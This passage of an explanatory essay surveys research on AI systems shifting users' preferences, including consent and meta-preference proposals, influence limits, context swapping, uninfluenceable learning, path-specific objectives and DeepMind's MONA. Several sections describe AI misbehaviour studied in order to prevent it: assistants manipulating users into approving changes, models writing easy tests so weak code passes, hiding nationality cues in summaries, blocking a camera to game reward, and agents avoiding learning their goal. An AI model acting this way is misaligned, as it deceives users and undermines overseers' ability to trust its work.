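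The simulations also include sudden shocks. After a large one, users with a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those with a strong pull (α = 0.5) remained badly adapted throughout a run of 150 steps. The paper's equations imply that these users would eventually catch up if conditions stayed the same after the shock, although the paper describes them as trapped. With the default settings, their remaining gap eventually halves about every 89 steps, compared with 32 for the weaker pull. Lock-in here therefore means a long delay, which could still be serious if another shock comes before they recover.

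The delay can spread to institutions. If conditions partly depend on what people value, users who change slowly also slow the changes around them. The study calls this double stagnation. When institutions respond to people as fast as people learn from their surroundings, society moves at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. Adding an assistant with the default pull reduces that fraction from half to a third.

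These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. In the model, the pull towards the past has almost no benefits, so its best strength is unsurprisingly as close to zero as possible. The model also treats current conditions as the right guide to what people should value. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that conditions can worsen, for example if human rights protections erode, and that an attachment to older values might then protect people.

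The suggested remedy has the same problem. The assistant would weaken its pull, and update its record faster, whenever the user's values no longer suited current conditions. To do this, it would need an estimate of which values do suit those conditions. That estimate would be a privileged standard, which someone would have to choose.

### How general is the trade-off?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers face a difficult choice, and suggest that it may have no straightforward solution. Developers can build cautious systems that help only where the benefit is uncontroversial, and give up much of what the systems could do. Or they can make contested judgements about which influence is acceptable, and risk causing bad influence.

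Its examples are small, with at most a few states of mind and a few actions. They can still refute the claim that a given objective always works, because that takes only one counterexample. Derek's case is a counterexample for the initial reward objective, even if no real poet resembles him. The examples cannot show how often such failures happen, or that an objective nobody has yet thought of would also fail.

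The examples also show the benefits of caution better than its drawbacks. Carroll and colleagues mark each selected policy as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess. By these marks, constrained real-time reward does acceptably in all five cases, though with some hesitation about Diana and Charlie. Its caution gives up little in these examples because they contain hardly any help that everyone would want. The evidence that caution gives up a lot comes from outside the examples, from tutors and therapists, whose job is to change people.

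Bob's and Diana's cases have identical numbers, so any objective that uses only the contents of the model will fail to distinguish them, even one nobody has proposed yet. An objective that also uses further information about the person or the influence might distinguish them.

How much usefulness developers must give up also depends on the task. An assistant that books a train can follow the user's current wishes with little risk of lock-in, but one that advises a teenager for ten years cannot. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve. However, a good teacher or friend usually has some idea of how the person would feel about being changed, which the model's scores leave out.

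## Asking people whether they approve of the change

In the formal model, Bob can score conspiracy content and Diana can score a nudge, but neither can score the change in their own preferences that would make them like it. One proposal is to ask people whether they approve of such a change, and to allow the system to make it if they do.

Suppose Leila finds opera dull but suspects she is missing something, and would like to come to love it. Tom wants a cigarette after every meal but wants to stop wanting them. An assistant that went only by their present tastes would keep Leila away from opera and remind Tom to buy cigarettes, and both would have reason to object.

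Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, calls desires about which desires to have *second-order desires*. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare explain the idea with two drug addicts. One craves the drug but wants not to want it. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which of his desires he should act on. Tom, who wants to stop craving cigarettes, resembles the first addict. An assistant that helped him lose the craving would change him in a way he already wants, while the wanton has no such wish for an assistant to follow.

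AI researchers use the broader term *meta-preference* for a preference about which preferences to have or how they may change.

### What clicks leave out

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that no rule about influence will work without information about whether people approve of the change. Suppose a video site shows Leila and her neighbour Jon the same opera clips for a month, and both come to love opera. Leila had hoped for this, but Jon is saving for a house and would much rather not have acquired an expensive taste. The site has had the same effect on both of them, and their clicks are identical. Avoiding all influence would let Leila down, but allowing this much wrongs Jon.

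Ashton and Franklin make this objection to several earlier methods. One, from Carroll and colleagues' work on recommenders, penalizes "unnatural" shifts in preferences, and treats a shift as natural if random recommendations would also have produced it. Random videos would probably not have made either neighbour an opera lover, so the penalty would apply equally to both. The objection is sound as far as it goes, because a rule based only on how preferences change cannot distinguish two people whose preferences change in the same way. Meta-preferences could also distinguish Diana from Bob, if she wanted to be changed and he did not.

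Learning these preferences takes more than one question. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, but Ashton and Franklin point out that a person with a guilty pleasure doesn't necessarily want to lose it. People also care how a change comes about. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. Such a person might welcome a series of good mushroom recipes but refuse hypnosis.

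The paper suggests that a recommender could show users what it has inferred about them. If it has inferred that a user likes 1970s musicals, the user can say whether that is right, and the system can treat a wrong inference as an anomaly.

A second-order desire isn't always the better guide, though. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, Knobe (2024) describes Sandra, who is addicted to heroin and wishes she could stop craving it. Many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self, but Knobe rejects the idea that they feel this because her wish is second-order. A man whose family taught him that dancing is sinful may wish he didn't love it, and a good friend might side with his love of dancing.

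### Glad either way

Asking people afterwards seems to avoid some of these difficulties, since they then know what the new preference is like. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a test of this kind for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. A nudge passes if the people it steered would judge themselves better off for it. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) argues that this test gives no single answer for some life-changing decisions, because people might be happy with whichever option they chose.

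These decisions involve *transformative experiences*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, such experiences teach people what an experience is like, which they could not have learned without having it, and change their core preferences and goals.

*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) illustrates the problem through the example of a person deciding whether to adopt a child. It uses numbers to represent how much the person values each possible life at each time.

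| When the person judges | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| After staying child-free | 12 | 8 |

This person will be glad to be a parent if the government nudges them to adopt, and glad to be child-free if it leaves them alone. Since they will approve of whichever life they end up living, their approval can't be used to choose between the two. Paul and Sunstein think measures of welfare might settle the matter, although the goods of two such different lives may be hard to compare.

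Better information would not help, because the person in Thaler and Sunstein's test already has all the relevant evidence, plenty of time and no irrational habits of thought. The parent approves because their values have changed, and they need not be mistaken about anything.

Later approval can also favour the wrong option. Pettigrew adapts a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman in which Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that child and would not swap them for another. She will be glad she didn't wait, but that is a bad reason to conceive now.

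### When approval earns the reward

Deborah's later approval comes from love and nobody arranged it, but a system that earns points for approval has a reason to arrange it. Suppose that changing what Alice wants gains her assistant 10 points, and the developers deduct 15 if she disapproves of the change. If she disapproves, the assistant loses 5 points overall. But if it can talk her into approving and loses only 3 points in doing so, it gains 7 overall.

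The developers could also ask Alice whether she approves of how she came to approve, and deduct another 15 points if she doesn't. If the assistant loses 3 more points by winning her over on this question, it still gains 4. A third question would reduce the gain to 1, and a fourth would turn it into a loss of 2, so the assistant would leave her alone. Extra questions could therefore deter the assistant if it had to win each answer separately. But a single persuasive account of why she used to worry too much might win all the answers at once, and the gain would then stay at 7 however many questions the developers added. The desire machine is the extreme case, because a single operation wins approval at every level.

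Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could aim to change people's meta-preferences and so get their permission for its other changes, though they don't know how easy this would be. They defend relying on meta-preferences by arguing that these are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, which it might take something like a chronic illness to change. But an assistant has far more time and many more arguments than a restaurant does, and Alice's assistant wore down her wish to be healthy by soothing her.

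Some philosophical theories of autonomy, or self-government, face the same regress. They hold that people govern themselves when they endorse the motives they act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) raises the objection that brainwashing could produce the endorsement too. If a further endorsement has to support the first, brainwashing could also have produced that one.

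According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt tried to stop the regress by appealing first to a person's decisive commitments and later to their satisfaction with their motives, meaning an absence of restlessness or resistance. This may describe what it is like to be at one with oneself, but it would be a poor target for an AI system, because the system could reach it by wearing down the person's resistance.

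### Consent beforehand

Asking people before the change removes the simplest form of this incentive. If Leila agrees on Monday to a month of opera clips, watching them can't alter the answer she has already given. Requiring prior consent also settles Alice's case, because her original instruction didn't give the assistant permission to make her comfortable with burgers.

Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender that understood how an item would change a user should ask the user before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers before they watch, but note that these warnings describe a film's content rather than its effect on the viewer. A recommender would have to predict the effect on each person, which is much harder.

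The AI system would also have to word the question. *Constructive Alignment* cites the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the probabilities are the same. If the system is rewarded when users approve, training will favour whatever wording gets their approval. Developers could have someone else write the questions, but the system might still influence the user before asking.

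People may find it hard to say whether they approve of a change, even if the question is honest. Before a transformative experience, they don't know what they are agreeing to. For example, someone who has never been a parent can learn a great deal about parenthood without learning what it would be like for them.

Repeated consent raises a different problem, because each change alters the preferences that shape the person's next answer. Suppose someone will always accept a political feed up to 2 points more extreme than their present views, on a scale from 0 to 10, and their views then shift to match the feed. Starting at 0, they would refuse to move to 10 in one step, but they would get there by agreeing to five steps of 2 points. Asking at the start for consent to the whole series of changes would prevent this, if someone could predict them.

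A strict rule of prior consent would also exclude good changes that people hadn't thought to want. A child who sees no point in fractions won't consent to becoming interested in them. Adults also picked up many of their interests from people who never asked permission.

### Approval before and after

One could require people to approve of the change both before and after it. This is less demanding than ParetoUD, which consults every self the person could become. It still blocks the nudge towards adoption in the first example, because the person valued a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8 and so would have said no beforehand.

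Pettigrew shows that a change can pass the double test when it shouldn't. In another version of the adoption case, the person starts out valuing parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 120. After adopting, they value parenthood at only 12 and a child-free life at 8. They want to adopt beforehand and are glad afterwards that they did, but they now value the life they have far less than they once valued either option. They answer sincerely both times, but each time they compare the two lives only by the values they hold at that moment, so their answers don't reflect the drop.

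Pettigrew would ask both times, but apply his weighting of selves to each answer. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight, adoption in this second case scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, against 120 for staying child-free, so the nudge fails the test. The calculation relies on comparing one self's 12 with another's 120, and a disillusioned parent might just score more harshly.

The same weights give a surprising result in the first case. Adoption scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for staying child-free, so the government may nudge a contentedly child-free person into parenthood. Pettigrew accepts this if those really are the weights the person would use. But almost any weights would give the same result, because the later self is so enthusiastic that adoption wins unless the present self gets more than about 97% of the weight. If a system could make the later self value the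 new life at 1,280, the present self would need more than 99.6%. Averaging therefore gives a persuasive system a reason to produce very strong approval rather than mild approval.

Asking people whether they approve both before and after a change still has some value. The second question catches changes that people agreed to and then regretted, unless the system can reliably produce approval afterwards. In that case, the second question adds little, and protection depends mostly on the first.

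### Judging how the change came about

Another option is to judge the process that changed the person's values instead of asking whether they approve of the result. In a 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She develops the argument in a series of posts, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*.

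Ammann describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects there is something in it and spends weeks listening until he hears what his friend hears. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches video after video picked out by a recommender. Loving jazz is equally harmless in each case, so the problem with Elsa's change must be how it happened. Ammann suggests that legitimacy depends on how far people direct the change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. By this standard Daniel's change is legitimate, Elsa's is not, and Finley's is in between, because nobody coerced him but he didn't ask for the videos and may have found it hard to stop watching.

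A standard for how preferences are changed can stop the regress, because other people can check parts of the process without relying on the changed person's opinion. An auditor can read the conversations and see whether Alice's assistant told her anything false, hid what it was doing or made it hard for her to stop using it.

It is harder to check whether a person is able to stop. Alice could have restored her original instruction on any evening, but the assistant's soothing had removed her wish to. The option to stop protects people only while they still have a reason to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more general difficulty for theories of autonomy, that it is very hard to say which influences undermine a person's own reasoning without already assuming an idea of self-government.

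Ammann presents the account as a starting point and accepts that it would rule out some good outcomes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless the button somehow left people in control of the change.

It may also matter who does the influencing. Pettigrew considers people who have no settled view about how to weigh their future selves, and asks whether a government may nudge them into goals they would not have chosen. They would endorse the goals afterwards, so the nudge is acceptable under a theory of autonomy based on endorsement. Pettigrew still objects that governments, and perhaps any actor with great power over someone's life, should not shape people's goals in this way. A company whose assistant talks to millions of people every day may have a good deal of this power, whereas a friend who drags Leila to the opera has little.

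### A limit on the size of the change

*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, combines several standards. The system pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only through policies that respect certain limits. The paper calls these limits meta-preferences, although they are rules for the system and do not have to match what any particular user wants.

One limit requires that people not be too dissatisfied when they look back on the change. It relies on their final preferences, so it shares the weakness of final reward. Another limit requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences not be expected to grow. This limit doesn't depend on approval. It would stop an assistant from telling Alice that burgers are healthy, but it would not stop the desire machine, whose users can have accurate beliefs.

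The limit on influence itself compares the person's preferences with those they would have had under a baseline policy:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step t

θₜ is the person's preferences at step t, π is the system's policy, π₀ is the baseline policy, and E is the expected value. d measures the gap between the preferences expected under π and those expected under π₀. B limits the sum of these gaps over the whole period, and δ_max limits the gap at any one step.

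Suppose Leila's liking for opera would stay at 2 out of 10 without her assistant, but with its help rises by 1 point a week for four weeks and then stays at 6. If the assistant starts in the first week of a ten-week period, the weekly gaps between the two levels are 1, 2, 3 and then 4 in each of the seven remaining weeks, which add up to 34. If it starts in the seventh week, they add up to only 10. With B set at 20, the assistant is allowed to make this change late in the period but not early, although the change is the same size and she would presumably prefer it sooner.

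Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from the baseline. If δ_max is 1, Leila can never get past 3 out of 10, however slowly she changes. A limit on speed would have to compare each week's distance from the baseline with the previous week's.

Expected values can also hide large changes. If a feed is equally likely to move someone's politics 4 points to the left or 4 points to the right, the expected position doesn't change, so the measured influence is zero. Comparing the full range of likely outcomes would avoid this.

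Later versions could correct these faults in a first sketch. The paper also leaves B, δ_max, the measure of distance and the baseline open, and says that each choice reflects moral commitments as well as facts. Deciding who should make these choices is harder than correcting the faults. If a regulator sets one limit for everybody, the limit may be too tight for Leila and too loose for Jon. If each user sets their own, the limit becomes a form of prior consent, and the assistant may gain by persuading them to raise it. If the company sets the limit, it decides how much it may influence its own customers.

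The baseline can matter as much as the limit. If developers compare each new version of an assistant with the one before, ten versions that each move people 1 point further could move them 10 points without any version exceeding a limit of 1. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people are already on a harmful path, such as addiction. Tom will go on craving cigarettes if nobody intervenes, so an assistant's influence in helping him quit would count toward the limit. If the baseline were what a good counsellor would do, leaving him alone would count toward it instead.

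## Training and design methods meant to remove the incentive

If an assistant is allowed to change someone up to a limit, it still scores higher by going all the way to that limit. Some researchers have therefore tried to remove the benefit of changing people. Developers could train a system so that it never gets credit for the later effects of its actions, or give it a goal that those actions cannot affect. They could also exclude from the score any gain that comes through changes in a person's preferences.

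### Keeping later benefits out of training

Training that rewards each action only for its immediate result should never reinforce slow efforts to change someone's preferences. Krueger and colleagues checked this with *unit tests*, tasks so simple that a learner will almost certainly act on any incentive it can detect through training.

In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers each round. Both average 0, so the best guess for each is 0. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number in the next round is exactly 0 and easy to predict. A learner fails the test if it makes bad guesses now to get easier rounds later.

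The other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Here the learner plays against its own previous move and receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. Over many rounds, constant cooperation earns 0 a round and constant defection −0.5. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour here, because it stands for giving up reward now to change the environment, as Priya's assistant did when it spent time lowering her hopes. The researchers trained the learner to maximize only its present reward, so it passes the test by defecting.

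Ordinary training passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training as an outer loop, a second layer of training that compares whole learners. It runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The reward stayed the same and each learner still learned only from the present round, but large populations with short intervals between replacements often failed. A learner that happens to cooperate for several rounds outscores the defectors, so the outer loop copies it.

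Learners failed even when the outer loop compared rewards from a single round, in which cooperating can only lose points. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happens because learners tend to repeat their actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it earns 0, while a habitual defector earns −0.5. The same correlation can cause a learner with no outer loop to fail. The researchers tested Q-learning, a common method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, and in 10 of 30 runs the learner came to cooperate most of the time. This happened only when they gave it a particular starting position and a made-up first memory, so the result shows that such failures are possible but not that they are common.

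Developers can therefore make training far-sighted without meaning to. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on users' reactions to single messages, then gives ten versions to ten groups of users and keeps the version whose users are most satisfied after a month. The training doesn't reward gradually soothing users, but the choice between versions does. Someone who read the training code would find a horizon of one message and might conclude that the chatbot had no incentive to change users.

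### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*. They run several copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy after each round, so any benefit from a learner's changes to its copy goes to the next learner placed there.

Suppose one learner in the prisoner's dilemma test cooperates and all the others defect. Without swapping, the cooperator earns 0 a round while the others earn −0.5, so the outer loop copies it. With swapping, it always enters an environment where another learner has just defected, so it earns −1, while the learner that enters the environment it left earns 0.5. The cooperator now has the lowest score, so the outer loop replaces it.

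Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with copying after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The chatbot company could do something similar by moving its users between the ten versions every day. No version would then get credit for users it had soothed the week before, but the company could no longer tell which version helped people most over a month.

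The method did not work in a more complicated simulation of a news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender tried to give the top spot to the article each user would click. Seeing a topic in the top spot always made users more interested in it, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and after a few hundred steps it usually consisted of a single type.

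Adding context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes. The method relies on the copies staying similar, but the simulated users in different copies developed different interests, so a recommendation that was right in one copy could be wrong in another. Groups of real users would presumably develop different interests too.

The simulation results show that changing the training method can increase the drift in users' interests even when the measure of success stays the same. They don't show how much real recommenders change people, because the researchers built the drift into the simulation. Population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, but less in those below that level. A developer who tested only a weak early version might have thought it was the safer method.

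### Goals that the learner cannot influence

Training an AI tutor or financial adviser to be short-sighted would make it much less useful. The alternative is to put no limit on how far ahead the system plans, but give it a goal it cannot change. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study systems that learn their goal while pursuing it, as an assistant does when it asks its user what to do, in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*.

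Their example is a child who asks one parent which career to aim for and adopts the answer as a goal. Success is worth 10 points if the goal is to be a banker, but only 1 point if it is to be a doctor. How much power the child has over the goal depends on the parents:

| What the parents will say | Type of learning |
|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor, and the child knows this | Riggable |
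| Each parent is equally likely to say either, whatever the other says | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Both will give the same answer, which the child doesn't yet know | Uninfluenceable |

Learning is *riggable* if the learner's behaviour can change the goal it ends up with on average. In the first row, the child can become a banker just by asking the mother. In the second row, learning is *unriggable* because each answer has a one-half chance whichever parent the child asks. But the choice of parent can still determine the answer when the two disagree. Learning is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts that the learner's behaviour doesn't affect. In the third row, the family has already decided, and asking only reveals the decision.

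An agent whose learning process is riggable can sometimes score higher by avoiding learning its goal. Armstrong and colleagues built a small grid world in which a robot can walk to either parent to ask about its goal, to some money (worth 10 if the goal is banking) or to a stethoscope (worth 1 if the goal is medicine). Each move costs 0.1. If the robot asks neither parent, it treats the two goals as equally likely. When both parents would say "doctor" and the robot could predict this, it learned not to ask and went straight for the money. It scored this as half of 10, minus 0.1, or 4.9 points. Under the medical goal its parents would have given it, the robot earned −0.1, while fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

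Russell's hotel-booking robot gained by asking Harriet because her preference was already settled. The grid-world robot's goal becomes medicine only once it asks, so its uncertainty gives it a reason not to ask. An assistant built the same way could score higher by never checking whether Alice still wants to eat well.

Making the learning unriggable is not enough to remove the incentive. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is supposed to win with whichever colour it gets. Before the toss, it can switch the goals, so that it tries to make black win when it plays white and white win when it plays black. White's victory is still the goal half the time, so the learning is unriggable. But the program does better by switching, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

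Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable, and illustrate the method with a goal written in an envelope. If developers tell an AI to pursue whatever goal is in the envelope an hour from now, it can write an easy goal and put it inside. If they instead tell it to pursue the goal that *would have been* in the envelope had they never switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own, because doing so gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there. In general, developers choose a default policy, work out which goal the system would have learned by following it, and have the system pursue that goal regardless of what it actually does.

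For Alice, this means serving the wishes she would have had if she had never used the assistant. That is close to natural-shifts reward and has the same drawback, since the assistant would ignore anything it had helped her discover about herself. It is also hard to carry out, because nobody can check what Alice would have wanted this June without the assistant. The grid world was easier because the default policy was to walk to the mother, and anyone could work out what she would say.

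The method also makes later corrections harder. Armstrong and colleagues think a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so developers have to specify a great deal in advance. For example, even an instruction as simple as "ask a parent" requires them to define what counts as a parent and what counts as asking.

### The heroin model

A system can treat someone's preferences as fixed and still change the person. In the blog post *Heroin model*, Armstrong describes an AI that can either force heroin on someone or leave them alone. The AI assumes that the person has one unchangeable set of preferences and always acts rationally on them. At first it knows little except that people think heroin is bad, so it leaves the person alone.

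The AI learns exactly how people behave. They desperately seek more heroin after a forced dose and moderately avoid it otherwise. If people are always rational and their preferences never change, the only explanation is that they strongly want heroin if the AI forces it on them and mildly want to avoid it if the AI doesn't. If satisfying a strong preference is worth 2 points and satisfying a mild one is worth 1, the AI scores higher by forcing heroin on people and then supplying more.

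In the AI's model, the person's preferences are unchanged, but we would say that the drug overrode them. The AI's assumption about how behaviour reflects preferences is wrong. Learning to predict people better made this AI more dangerous, and more observation won't correct the assumption, because some sufficiently complicated set of preferences will fit any behaviour.

A commenter on the post objected that the AI's evidence doesn't favour forcing the drug. The person never chooses whether the AI forces it on them, so their behaviour cannot show whether they prefer being forced or being left alone. If we subtracted 1,000 points from everything that follows a forced dose, the person would behave exactly the same, but the AI would leave them alone. A reply suggested treating the strength of the drug-seeking as evidence of how much the person values heroin. The objection to this was that it could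 equally be evidence of how bad it is to go without.

They also disagreed about whether the AI was making the person's preferences easier to satisfy. Someone who once cared about art and meaning may now want only heroin, which sounds easier to satisfy, but the addict might want twice as much as the AI can supply. An AI that was really looking for easy preferences would be closer to Forrester's desire machine, and would give people wishes that have already come true, such as a wish that light should travel faster than 100 metres per second.

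The commenter was right that the AI's decision depends on a number that cannot be inferred from behaviour, like the correction to the flattered customer's scores. But this does not make the AI safe, because it still forces the drug on the person for some values of that number.

The commenter suggested finding the number by watching whether the person tries to bring the event about or prevent it. Someone who resists the injection shows that being drugged is worse. If the person does neither, the AI should value the two situations equally, so it gains nothing by switching between them. This rule would remove the assistant's incentive to soothe Alice, who neither sought the soothing nor resisted it. But her failure to resist was partly due to not noticing, and the rule would treat it as indifference.

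### Drawing the routes to the reward

To remove an incentive to change someone, developers first have to find out where it comes from. A *causal influence diagram* represents a decision problem, using arrows to show what directly affects what. It marks the system's decisions, the quantities that make up its score (called utilities), and other relevant factors. An arrow into a decision shows what the system knows when making that decision. Researchers still use these diagrams for new problems, such as how to get an AI system to report what it knows (*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, 2026).

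For a recommender that chooses posts and earns a point for each click, the diagram contains two routes:

posts → clicks

posts → opinions → clicks

Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an *instrumental control incentive* over something if it can change its score by changing that thing. They prove that such an incentive can exist only if the diagram has a route from the system's decision through that thing to its score. The second route passes through the user's opinions, so the recommender may have an incentive to control them, though it would have none if every opinion led to the same number of clicks. Designers could remove this route by rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions.

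This result depends on the diagram being accurate. *Discovering Agents* (2022) re-examines the redesigned recommender and finds that, on one plausible interpretation, it would still adapt its posts if people began to respond to influence differently. That suggests it is steering them, although the original diagram shows no incentive to do so. The paper concludes that this casts doubt on how reliable such diagrams are, including those used by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt.

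### Scoring only some effects

Farquhar and colleagues begin by marking parts of the world as *delicate*. A delicate state is one for which it is hard to specify a reward and which deliberate action can easily harm. Political beliefs are an example, since few people would trust a company to write down how many points each belief is worth. A *path-specific objective* then ignores whatever the system gains by way of the delicate state:

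path-specific score of an action = expected total reward if the system takes the action, but the delicate state develops as it would have under a default action

In the researchers' illustration, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gets the robot there late and earns 1 point. A short path earns 10 points, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. Under the ordinary objective, the robot's best plan is to push the person into the river and take the short path. The researchers then treat the person's position as delicate and score every plan as if the person stayed where they are. Pushing no longer opens the short path in the robot's calculations, so the robot takes the long one.

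If the person has already fallen into the river for some other reason, the robot takes the short path, because the scoring starts from where the person is now. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a simple penalty for pushing would also have worked here. They intend their method for cases such as political beliefs, where nobody knows what to penalize.

Developers also have to decide how the delicate state would have changed under the default. They can simulate a policy they trust, apply a rule for how such states normally change, or assume the state stays as it is at the moment of decision. Assuming it stays fixed resembles initial reward but removes one cause of lock-in, because the assistant no longer gains by keeping Alice from changing her mind. But the assistant then plans on an assumption that its own predictions may contradict. For example, it might buy a month's supply of vegetables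 when Alice is about to stop liking them.

The main practical difficulty is that the score depends on a situation that can't occur. After an assistant has spent a week soothing Alice, developers would need to know how she would respond to it the next week if she had the preferences she would have had without the soothing. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments generally cannot measure such effects beyond a single step. Simulations can, and developers can approximate the effects by making further assumptions, but developers also need a way to observe preferences and beliefs.

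### No reason to change someone, and no reason not to

The researchers tested the objective in the news recommender simulation described above. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought it acceptable for a recommender to win visits by being good. All three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in interests, with little loss of accuracy. Loyalty continued to change as before, as the researchers intended. The system could therefore still gain by losing users who were hard to predict, which some developers might find unacceptable.

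Users' interests still drifted, but more slowly. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender causes more drift because it shows each user the same topics more often. Context swapping seemed to reduce the drift at first, but only because it slowed learning. It later made the recommenders more accurate, which increased the drift.

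Removing a system's incentive to change someone doesn't give it a reason to avoid changing them. Suppose the ice-cream robot can take either of two long paths, each worth 1 point, and one is so narrow that the robot would knock the person into the river as it passed. The path-specific objective scores both paths at 1, so the robot might take the narrow one.

A system may even prefer the harmful option for reasons other than the change it causes. In another invented case, a reader with their present opinions clicks on a calm report 5 times in 10 and on an angry one 6 times in 10. The angry report also pushes their politics towards an extreme. Under the path-specific objective, the recommender gets no credit for any extra clicks that result from this change. It still shows the angry report, because the reader's present opinions already make that report the more clicked of the two. To prevent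 this, developers would have to add a penalty for changing the reader that outweighs the one extra click per 10 showings, which means deciding how bad the change is. Some researchers have tried penalties of this kind on recommenders.

Farquhar and colleagues recognize that the content someone finds most interesting, given their present views, might also radicalize them. Their method is enough only for states that are hard to change by accident, and they suggest political beliefs may be one such state. This stability is hard to prove, though a single counterexample can disprove it. Competing influences also do less to stabilize the beliefs of someone who hears mostly from one assistant.

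### Applying the methods to language models

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have applied context swapping to a language model, or path-specific objectives to the preferences of a chatbot's users. The evidence for both methods comes from toy problems and simulated readers.

Some recent work on language models uses causal influence diagrams for other purposes. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has a language model draw a diagram of its task before acting and revise it as it works. This may help the model notice a harmful consequence, but it doesn't change the incentives from its training. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which covers long-term personal assistants, points out that a diagram only describes the incentives a system has. It proposes building incentives into the running assistant and measuring whether they change its behaviour.

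The closest application to language models is *MONA*, from Google DeepMind. Like the learners in the unit tests, a model trained this way is not rewarded for the later results of its actions. But an overseer scores each action partly by how much it seems likely to help later, so the model can still learn a long plan if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

In one experiment, a Gemini model first wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which its poor code then passed. Trained with *MONA*, it earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The experiment closely resembles the case of Priya's assistant because both systems gain by lowering the standard by which someone will judge their later work.

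The protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them based on the summaries. The researchers had constructed the data so that knowing the nationality would improve the decisions. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. *MONA* prevented this when the overseer judged the summary itself. When approval instead depended on letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision and checking the result, the model hinted at nationality again. Scoring an assistant by how satisfied its users turn out to be is also a judgement by results, so it could have the same problem.

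It also seems hard to train a good substitute for the overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the third test from the *MONA* paper, a grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera to get rewarded for two. In the original results, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time, while *MONA* with ideal approval led to no cheating and the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the ideal approval with a model trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best version never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath used about 1,500 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might well improve the result. It might also lead to cheating, since an agent that mostly fails at its task has had little chance to learn to cheat.

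*MONA* gives up some performance for safety, and in January 2025 its developers advised against using it on the systems of the time. They also say it cannot prevent influence that is rewarded in a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. The model still gains by misleading whoever gives the approval. If Alice gives the approval, an assistant trained this way has no incentive to spend weeks wearing down her worries, but it can still earn her approval tonight by telling her that one burger won't hurt.

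## Recommender systems that shift their users

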